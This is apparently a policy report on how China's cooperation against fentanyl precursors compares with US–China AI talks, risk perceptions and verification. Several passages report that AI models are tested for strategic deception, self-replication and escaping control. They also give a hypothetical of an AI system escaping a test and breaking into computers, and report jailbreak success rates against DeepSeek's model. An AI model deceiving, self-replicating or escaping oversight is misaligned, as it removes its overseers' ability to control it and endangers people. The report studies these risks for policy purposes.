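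A US commission on synthetic opioids concluded that China's chemical and drug industries had "outpaced the government's efforts to regulate them", according to the Congressional Research Service. China has between 160,000 and 400,000 chemical manufacturers and distributors, many without legal approval. Closing a company may achieve little. William Kinghorn, a former DEA agent, told ProPublica that Chinese authorities had banned or closed companies linked to one of his main suspects, but that the same people were soon running similar companies under other names.

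Local officials may have little reason to inspect chemical exporters closely, even if Xi had promised enforcement. Donald Im, who led DEA investigations focused on China, said that officials can rise in the Communist Party if their local chemical industries prosper, and that some also make money through kickbacks or investments. Beijing sets growth targets for the provinces, so an inspector who closes a successful exporter can make his superiors look bad. In commentary for the South China Morning Post's *Impact of a US-China breakthrough on the fentanyl crisis*, Dong Lei, who runs a Hong Kong consultancy, says that entrenched political elites in China may see fentanyl as a uniquely American problem.

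The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Role in the Fentanyl Crisis* (2024) contains a good reply to the argument about state capacity. During a campaign against pollution, China shut down 30 to 40 per cent of its production capacity for monosodium glutamate and certain dyes and pesticides. So the central government can override local interests when it cares enough. But pollution is easier to find than a few drums of precursor, and it harms Chinese people, which probably helps explain why the government made the effort.

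There may also be fewer serious offenders than the size of the industry suggests. Committee investigators searched seven trading sites and found 2,048 companies offering drugs, precursors or other chemicals on an American watchlist. Many of the companies shared telephone numbers, email addresses or other details. About a third of the trade the investigators identified was in Shanghai and Wuhan, so police could start there.

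Limited capacity doesn't explain why cooperation rose and fell, because China's ability to answer American police did not suddenly change when it suspended cooperation in August 2022 or resumed it in November 2023. But weak local enforcement may well explain why the results were modest even in good years.

### Did China intend the harm?

Some Americans think Beijing wants fentanyl to kill Americans. In February 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, suggested that China might be doing it "deliberately", according to Willemyns (2025), in *Rubio accuses China of 'reverse' Opium War via fentanyl*. The most detailed evidence cited for this view comes from the House Select Committee, which published its report in April 2024, five months after Woodside. The committee concluded that the Chinese government:

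- subsidised exports of fentanyl materials and other synthetic drugs through tax rebates;
- gave grants and awards to companies that openly sold them;
- owned shares in several companies tied to trafficking;
- failed to prosecute manufacturers and sometimes warned the targets of American investigations;
- let companies sell precursors openly on the Chinese internet;
- censored advertisements for drug sales inside China but not for exports;
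- benefited strategically and economically from the crisis.

The most serious allegation concerns tax rebates. China refunds some or all of the value-added tax on many exports, depending on the product. The committee found that the lists of eligible products had included at least 17 narcotics with no legitimate use, 14 of them variants of fentanyl. In April 2024 a government website still listed the full 13 per cent rebate for fentanyl drugs and for two precursors that China had controlled in 2018. The committee rejects the idea that this was an old clerical mistake, because officials had changed the rates and the products several times.

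This shows that the drugs were eligible for rebates, but the committee did not establish how much anyone was paid. To claim a rebate, exporters must declare the type and quantity of their goods. The committee reasonably argues that Chinese police could have used these declarations to find suppliers. But a seller who labels precursors as dog food would be unlikely to claim a rebate on them under their real name. ProPublica reported that the programme had put "billions of dollars" into fentanyl exports. That is hard to reconcile with Felbab-Brown's estimate that all the precursors for synthetic opioids may be worth only tens of millions of dollars. If they were worth $50 million, a 13 per cent rebate would come to $6.5 million.

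Biden administration officials did not endorse the finding when they briefed reporters. A committee spokesperson told National Review that officials at several agencies had no information to contradict it, which is weaker than confirming it.

The committee's evidence of tolerance is stronger. Its investigators posed as buyers and made clear that they wanted the chemicals for illegal purposes. Of the 27 sellers who replied, 26 offered to sell immediately. The offers came in 2024, after China had warned companies about such sales, so the warning evidently had not deterred these sellers. The Chinese embassy called the allegation that Beijing had fomented the crisis "totally groundless" and told ProPublica that the authorities had closed more than 1,000 online shops.

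The committee also found that a state prison in Shijiazhuang, in Hebei province, wholly owned a chemical company called Yafeng. Yafeng sold synthetic drugs abroad, including U-47700, an opioid that was illegal in both China and the United States. It advertised "hidden food bags" and promised that every shipment would clear customs. ProPublica checked the case with two research organisations, using Chinese corporate records and satellite photographs, and found that one of Yafeng's addresses was the prison's. The prison had owned the company for at least eight years.

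Yafeng is good evidence that a Chinese state body profited from the trade, but much weaker evidence of a plan made in Beijing, because the prison's managers could have been running the business for money. The prison's director left his post after becoming the target of a corruption inquiry in 2021. Nobody outside China seems to know how the inquiry ended or whether it was related to drugs.

Matt Cronin, a former federal prosecutor who led the committee's inquiry, had seen Chinese officials refuse to help when he took evidence against the Zheng organisation to Beijing in May 2018. They told him that the organisation's exports did not break Chinese drug law. When he showed them evidence of other offences under Chinese law, such as money laundering and false labelling, they said that the police unit for those offences was unavailable and turned down his offer to postpone his flight. His account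 suggests that the officials were using gaps in Chinese drug law as an excuse. But he was describing his own case, and a senior Chinese drug official later claimed that the Americans had provided no evidence of a crime under Chinese law.

To establish a motive, the committee cites a book on unconventional warfare by two Chinese military officers that lists "drug warfare" among many ways to fight without armies. The committee acknowledges that drugs are not the book's focus. A passage in a book about two decades old is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders decided to do.

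The State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs illicit drugs to the United States. Current and former officials told ProPublica that US national security agencies had not found conclusive evidence of a high-level campaign, partly because Washington had long treated fentanyl as a police matter and gathered little intelligence on the Chinese government's role. Ray Donovan, a former DEA chief of operations, believes there was a "deliberate strategy". Alan Kohler, who ran counterintelligence at the FBI, has seen no "smoking-gun evidence" of one but thinks Beijing's inaction could amount to tacit support.

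If Beijing had been trying to kill Americans with fentanyl, it would have had little reason to end direct shipments in 2019 or arrest the Hubei Aoks executives in 2024. Indifference explains both steps more simply, although Beijing could have taken them to hide its intentions. The committee itself describes fentanyl as something Beijing can negotiate over, which is close to Felbab-Brown's view.

### American pressure under Biden and Trump

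Steve Yates told the House subcommittee it was "undeniable" that tariffs had brought China to the negotiating table on fentanyl. Holden Triplett, a former FBI attaché in Beijing, told ProPublica that the Chinese system "responds to a negative incentive". Two good examples support their view. China agreed to the class-wide control when it faced a tariff increase, and it required licenses for precursor exports to North America nine months after the fentanyl tariff began.

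But pressure has often produced only resentment. China cooperated less after the 2020 sanction on the police laboratory. In April 2023 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that new sanctions had "seriously eroded" work against drugs, according to Voice of America, although Beijing had itself suspended that work eight months earlier.

China usually made some concession when Washington offered to ease a penalty or hold one back. In Buenos Aires, Trump postponed a tariff increase. Biden lifted a sanction after Woodside, and Trump halved a tariff after Busan. This fits the model, because a penalty gives Beijing a reason to act only if acting will reduce the penalty. Washington can therefore end up removing penalties it imposed for other reasons in exchange for Chinese help, as it did with the human rights sanction on the laboratory.

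In Liu's summary, Biden "rebuilt channels" and Trump "used leverage". Before the Counternarcotics Working Group first met, Biden's officials described it as a way to support "concrete enforcement actions" (White House, *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing*, 2024). By July the two sides were reviewing recent arrests (White House, *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Senior Official Meeting*, 2024). Regular meetings suit this kind of work because investigators need to exchange names and follow up on them. But Biden had already lifted the laboratory sanction, so he could no longer offer that concession if China was slow to act.

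Trump made fentanyl one of the main issues between the two countries, and Liu thinks this may have led China to list chemicals sooner. But she objects that a tariff on a whole country does not identify any supplier, and may encourage Beijing to offer visible rules without making local officials enforce them. After the FBI director, Kash Patel, visited China in November 2025, he reportedly said that Beijing had agreed to a plan to stop fentanyl-related chemicals, but neither government published enough detail for others to check it. Trump's foreign aid freeze had also worked against his own policy by temporarily stopping American programmes in Mexico for intercepting precursors and dismantling laboratories.

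The two presidents' approaches overlapped. Biden also used sanctions and indictments, and Trump's officials kept meeting Chinese police. Biden's approach produced the clearest arrests of fentanyl suppliers, in the Hubei Aoks case, and Trump's produced the licences. Liu's recommendation to combine regular contacts with leverage seems sensible, provided Washington tells Beijing exactly which actions would earn relief and does not grant all of it in advance.

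### The new controls of 2026

The Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026, but China still extended its licence requirements to three more chemicals in May and another two in September. This suggests that China had not introduced the licences only to get the tariff reduced.

Treaty obligations can't explain why China required special licences for precursor exports to North America, because the 1988 Convention does not require them. Protecting people in China is also a poor explanation, because a government mainly worried about its own drug users would have restricted sales inside China as well.

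The timing suggests that Beijing wanted successful summits, since both additions came close to the presidents' meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September. The Straits Times' *China curbs drug precursor exports ahead of Xi's US visit* reported that Xi was expected to discuss trade, artificial intelligence and the American war with Iran in Washington. Trump could also still raise other tariffs. China therefore had plenty to gain from a friendly meeting, and adding two chemicals to an existing list was a small concession.

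These additions are evidence against the view that China cooperated only because of the fentanyl tariff. They support a broader form of issue linkage, in which Beijing helps with drugs to improve the whole relationship. But two rounds of controls are not much evidence, and the case for linkage will be weaker if Beijing controls more chemicals when no summit is near or during a dispute.

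## How Washington and Beijing weigh AI risks, and the talks they have held

China added two chemicals to its export licence list before the Washington summit of September 2026, where the two governments also agreed to talk about artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese government's list of results, puts drugs sixth and AI seventh. The drug entry mentions joint cases and dozens of arrested suspects. In the AI entry, the governments promise a dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents. They had first agreed to hold AI talks almost three years earlier, and by the summit they had held one meeting devoted to AI and one session alongside trade negotiations.

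### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi revived cooperation on drugs at Woodside in November 2023 and also agreed to start government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Yang Tao, a senior Chinese Foreign Ministry official, chaired the meeting with two US officials, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. China also sent its internet regulator and its science, industry and economic planning agencies, and the United States sent its Commerce Department. The published list of participants includes no military body, so the delegations were poorly placed to discuss weapons.

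Each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. They agreed that AI brought opportunities as well as risks, but the Chinese account mentions no joint rule, test or warning system. China also objected to American "restrictions and suppression", which include export controls on advanced chips, and called for the UN to be the main forum for governing AI.

Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. This had been American policy since 2022, so China's agreement was new. Beijing probably gave up little by agreeing, since China was not known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. Biden left office two months later without a second round of the Geneva talks.

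### The revival in 2026

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting, reportedly planned for September, as the first AI dialogue under Trump's administration.

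Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had made with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July (Asia Times, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason, saying the world's two leading AI powers needed more transparency between them.

Bessent led the American team that met Vice-Premier He Lifeng's team in New York on 20 September. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks. In Geneva, China had brought its complaints about American restrictions into the AI talks. Keeping export controls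 off the agenda made a quarrel less likely, but it also excluded the AI dispute that matters most to Beijing.

### The American and Chinese texts of September

Each government published its own version of the results at the end of Xi's visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's version, which differs from the Chinese one in a few places.

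| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A two-way channel for SI incidents | A two-way channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

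Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Readers who take the American name literally might think that China had agreed to discuss such systems, though nothing in the Chinese text suggests that.

The two texts agree mainly because they contain little substance. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI system escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's computers. Neither text indicates whether Washington would have to tell Beijing, how soon, or whether it could first spend a month investigating.

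American officials also limited what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China had called in Geneva for a global framework with the UN at its centre. The two governments have therefore agreed to hold talks but disagree about whether those talks should lead to international rules.

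### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither of the September texts mentions testing before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

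On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Beijing kept the chip dispute from disrupting the summit or the wider trade truce, at least for now.

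In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or date. It also notes that he was under pressure at home over technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so the announcement may have been aimed partly at Americans.

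Bessent made a more specific claim that day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the Shenzhen talks. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is about AI in general and does not mention the military. The promise Bessent described is much broader than the one about nuclear weapons that both governments had put in writing in Lima.

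### Has the dialogue met?

The September negotiations probably count as the first meeting of the new dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them "dialogues" on 21 September, and both governments promise a "next exchange" in their texts. Taiwan's United Daily News also calls them the first round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). However, researchers at Fudan University count the 2024 Geneva meeting as the first round of intergovernmental AI talks.

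The Taiwanese newspaper also reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. It is unclear whether officials met that day.

Officials were preparing that round through the two countries' trade negotiation channel, and Bessent and He are responsible for both trade and AI. This gives the AI talks senior leaders who can make decisions, but it would also make it easy for either government to link discussions of AI accidents to bargaining over tariffs.

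### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Trump administration has treated it more as a subject for research than as a reason for binding rules. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, but its main aim is to win the AI race.

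By November 2026 Trump sounded more worried. "Problem is, it may be too super", he said when announcing the guardrails. But he also told Fox News that he would not accept rules that "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026), and that week he called AI "almost completely good".

Some Americans outside the administration are much more alarmed. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay arguing that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

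Chinese official documents directly describe the danger of losing control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, says future systems could acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and compete with people for control. Preventing loss of control is among its principles. But it is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

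State-backed researchers have also tested for this danger. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of Chinese and foreign models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, among other risks. The laboratory sorted the results into three zones: green, where developers could release a model with routine monitoring; yellow, where they needed stronger safeguards; and red, where they should suspend development or release. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone. Models have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to the current danger, though they are better evidence of which risks Chinese researchers think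 are worth testing for.

These documents and Xi's remarks may reflect real concern. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades preventing rivals to its authority from emerging, so it would have reason to fear a system nobody could command. Xi raised human control with Trump in person. The Shanghai laboratory also did much technical work that diplomacy alone would not have required.

A more sceptical view is that Beijing talks about safety and UN governance to present itself as more responsible than the United States, especially to developing countries, without making any Chinese company delay a model. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development in September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the calls as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported.

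The Foreign Ministry's remark is weaker evidence for the sceptical view than it appears. China is behind the United States in AI, and a slowdown in both countries could keep it there, so even a worried Chinese government might refuse one. The lack of binding rules against loss of control is harder to explain, because Beijing regulates AI strictly when it fears what a model might tell the public. Chinese researchers and technical officials probably do worry about loss of control, but China's leaders do not yet seem worried enough to slow their companies.

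### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Both governments say they want to stop people from using AI to do harm. At the White House in September, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. China's 2025 framework covers the danger that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That year's American action plan also treats biological weapons as a serious risk and calls for screening customers who order synthetic genetic material.

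The Shanghai laboratory's results give both countries some reason for concern. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models they tested belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A terrorist could use a model from either country to attack people in the other, and a pandemic that started this way would be unlikely to stay in one country.

The two countries disagree much more about cyberattacks. Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", which he called dangerous. This is implausible as a general statement, since criminals can misuse American models too. But it reflects the administration's view that the danger to Americans comes partly from products that Chinese companies release, and that the remedy is for American laboratories to stay ahead and provide better defences.

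Xi called for joint work against misuse but did not admit that Chinese models are a particular danger. He also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, whereas Bessent described guarding against China as America's best protection. The United States is probably more worried about this risk than China is, though Bessent also has a commercial reason to warn people about Chinese models.

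### Military error

An AI system could misread a radar signal, recommend an attack on the wrong target or escalate a crisis before officers could intervene. Both governments support human control in principle, but both want the military advantages of speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

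Bessent gave two descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement that would have different effects. If people must be involved in "any" military decision made with AI, a drone could not by itself choose and attack a single vehicle. If the rule covers only "major military actions", the drone could do so as long as a person had approved the wider operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which actions count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

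Even the stricter version might not prevent the errors that worry Liao. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is technically involved in the decision but may not have time to notice that the machine is wrong. Liao added that there were still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and he wanted governments to "do this homework before paying a terrible price".

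There is little sign that one government fears military error much more than the other. Both agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither has publicly given up a conventional weapon because of that agreement. US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them.

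### Threats to political stability

China regulates this risk much more strictly than the United States does. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A Chinese developer may therefore be able to release a model without testing it for self-replication, but not one that freely criticises the Communist Party.

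The United States has no comparable rule for AI sold to the public. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI", but it applies to models that federal agencies buy. His administration worries about political influence from China, and the action plan called for the government to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. But American leaders do not appear to see a chatbot that criticises them as a threat to the state.

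This difference could complicate the incident channel. If an American model helped people organise protests in China, Beijing might regard that as a serious incident, while Washington would probably call it free speech and refuse to discuss it. Neither of the September texts mentions political content, so the two governments have avoided this dispute without settling it.

### Falling behind the rival

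American officials have been clearest about the fear of falling behind. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. After Shenzhen he said the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

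The administration's policies match these statements. The November rules targeted a large part of China's supply of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented overseas data centres to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The White House has also accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Its memorandum, cited by Fudan University researchers, alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American systems. Beijing has called such accusations groundless.

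Chinese officials rarely describe falling behind as an AI risk, but they act as if it worries them. They objected to American restrictions in Geneva and again in November 2026. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under an American licence, and Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own supply. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026) that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage AI risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they may suspect that any American safety proposal is also meant to keep China behind.

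Washington and Beijing are about equally afraid of falling behind in AI, but that doesn't help them cooperate, because they can't both be ahead. They could, however, both become safer from terrorists or accidents.

### Where their perceptions differ most

Nobody has measured how much each government fears a given risk, so the table's comparisons are judgements based more on binding rules and official policy than on speeches.

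| Risk | More worried government | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to political stability | China | Large |
| Cyberattacks using Chinese models | United States | Fairly large |
| Terrorist use of AI for weapons | Neither clearly | Small |
| Military error | Neither clearly | Small |
| Loss of control | China in official documents, neither in binding rules | Small and uncertain |
| Falling behind the rival | Both | Small, but their aims conflict |

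It is harder to tell which country gives more weight to loss of control than it is for other AI risks. Chinese official documents give it more prominence than the Trump administration does, but the loudest public warnings have come from Americans who work in the industry or want to regulate it. Both governments' positions could change quickly. Trump went from resisting guardrails in September to promising joint ones in November, and a serious accident in either country could change its leaders' views faster than any dialogue.

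## What the fentanyl record implies for agreements on AI

Writers on US–China AI talks rarely mention fentanyl. One exception is Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection of essays by American and Chinese experts. He proposes that the two countries share information on people who try to misuse AI, and notes that they have shared information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, "albeit to a limited degree". He does not discuss how the drug cooperation went. The comparisons with fentanyl below are this report's inferences unless a named writer makes them.

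### Who suffers, who controls the source and what outsiders can see

Fentanyl was hard for Washington to deal with because most of the dead were American, many of the chemicals came from Chinese firms, and most of the evidence about enforcement was in Chinese factories and police files. For each AI risk, the table sets out who would be harmed, where the danger would come from, and where the evidence about enforcement would be. The entries are judgements, and some could change within a year.

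| Risk | Who would suffer | Who controls the source | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl, for comparison | Mostly Americans | Thousands of Chinese chemical sellers | Seizures and published lists, but not factories |
| Terrorist use of AI for weapons | People in both countries and elsewhere | Developers in both countries, until they release a model openly | Released models, but not unreleased ones |
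| Cyberattacks using Chinese models | Mostly Americans, in Washington's view | Chinese developers, until they release a model openly | Released models and traces of the attacks |
| Loss of control | Possibly everyone | The leading developers, mostly American | Damage and company reports, but not internal tests |
| Military error | Both countries and their neighbours | The two armed forces | Almost nothing |
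| Threats to political stability | The Chinese government, in its own view | Developers of foreign models, and their users | The models' public answers |
| Falling behind the rival | Whichever country is behind | The other country | Chip sales, data centres and released models |

Outsiders can inspect some AI models much more easily than a chemical factory. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, so US government researchers could test DeepSeek's R1-0528 without a Chinese official's permission. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article reposted by QOSHE, reports that the model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting around safety controls worked on it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American systems.

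China has less chance to check American models, because the leading US developers don't release theirs openly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that in 2026 the American company Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, its model that found previously unknown flaws in software. So with AI, Beijing may often be the government that cannot verify what the other is doing.

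Neither government can easily inspect the other country's unreleased models, which is where a loss of control might well begin.

### Paying for cooperation

China's largest concessions on fentanyl came when Washington held back or eased a penalty. If the same applies to AI, Beijing will want something in return for restricting models that mainly endanger Americans. Washington would presumably want something for restricting American chatbots that criticise the Communist Party, but free speech protections would probably rule out such a deal whatever China offered.

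The most obvious incentive the United States could offer China in return for cooperation on AI safety would be access to advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment has published a case against any such "chips for safety" deal, noting that Washington rejected one in 2024. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) argues that the AI dialogue must not be used for bargaining at all, because safety is too complex and changes too quickly for a government to achieve it as a "half-hearted concession" to another country.

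The record on fentanyl partly supports him. China responded to Washington's concessions with new lists of controlled chemicals, sometimes within weeks, but with much less visible enforcement. The lists were still useful. AI safety offers fewer such simple measures. Even the best researchers don't know how to keep more powerful systems safe, so a government can't just order its companies to do it.

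Offering China more chips would also be riskier than offering tariff relief. A lower tariff on toys did not help anyone make fentanyl, but more chips would help Chinese companies build more powerful models, and so could increase the danger that Washington was trying to reduce.

A government that trades its cooperation for concessions may be able to offer the same cooperation twice. Vanda Felbab-Brown told CNN (2025) that the second Trump administration gave China no credit for what it had done and promised under Biden. Beijing could therefore offer Trump "exactly the same actions" as a new concession. It could do the same with AI promises whenever a new US president disowned a predecessor's deal.

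But China has sometimes tightened its rules on a dangerous technology without any obvious concession in return. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to offspring, and set up a national ethics committee, as QOSHE recounts. Washington also seems to have conceded nothing for the two countries' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the governments negotiated only when and how to announce that policy, since each already favoured it.

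Neither step required China to give up much. The United States is more likely to have to offer something in return when a step demands a lot of China and mostly protects Americans.

### Talks that stop over something else

Beijing seems to see the AI dialogue as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like its earlier climate talks with Washington, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The comparison is discouraging because in August 2022 Beijing suspended the climate talks, along with drug cooperation, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It also cancelled meetings on safety at sea, even though a collision between warships would endanger sailors from both countries, so a shared danger does not fully protect talks from being suspended.

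A government can also ignore a channel without suspending it. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety.

The AI dialogue has already survived one dispute. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI risks despite the American chip restrictions of November 2026. That was a fairly mild test, because both presidents wanted a friendly meeting. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test, and the end of the trade truce in January 2027 might be too.

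China's drug laws stayed in force when it suspended drug cooperation with the United States, so changing domestic law may be the safest use of a period of good relations. Sheehan reaches a similar view without mentioning drugs. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two also exchange testing methods and learn how seriously the other takes each danger. A Chinese law requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities would probably survive a quarrel that ended these exchanges.

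### Published rules and actual enforcement

Outsiders can read China's export licence list for precursors, but they cannot tell how many licences China has refused. Promises about computers have been at least as hard to check. In 2015 the two governments pledged not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on each side's intent and neither trusted the other to judge that intent.

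The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing without signing any agreement. One of its reasons is that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which earlier arms control treaties could limit because ships are easy to count. Governments could count chips or data centres, but that would not show whether anyone tested a model before releasing it.

Zoe Liu's measures of drug enforcement, such as refused licences and closed firms, have rough counterparts in AI. Outsiders could look for delayed releases, withdrawn models and penalties for developers who skipped a test. There is already some evidence of this kind from the United States. In June 2026 the government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted its controls on Fable 5, according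 to MacCarthy and Schonander.

But Beijing could not compare these actions with a published rule. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, says the Trump administration was reviewing advanced models under a framework it kept secret. China's chemical lists are at least public. Before the September talks, Chinese state television argued that Washington should first prove that its rules bind American companies, and should subject those companies to outside audits.

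The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this demand. It cites state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of advanced models from January 2028. That assessment seems generous while the main federal framework remains secret. Chinese officials could now call American enforcement opaque, as American officials did for years about Chinese enforcement.

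### Restricted models and open substitutes

When China controlled two fentanyl precursors, traffickers switched to 4-AP, and when it controlled 4-AP, sellers advertised something else. The Lowy Institute compares precursor control to whack-a-mole and adds that traffickers could buy from India even if China regulated every possible ingredient.

A similar substitution can happen with AI models if malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either country. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage". In 2026, the US administration restricted some American models but exempted Chinese open-weight ones from its framework, according to the Center for American Progress. A criminal who couldn't get help from a restricted American model could therefore download a Chinese one, if it was good enough for the job.

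How much restricting a model achieves depends on how soon an open equivalent appears. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chris McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was eight months behind the United States in AI. If a Chinese developer openly released an equally capable model eight months after an American one, restricting the American model would delay open access to those capabilities by about eight months. That might be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but it would help much less against a danger that people cannot fix in that time.

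Substitution is a worse problem with AI than with precursors in one respect. A drug laboratory uses up its chemicals and has to order more, which gives police another chance to intercept the shipment. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, people can copy it indefinitely and the developer can't recall it.

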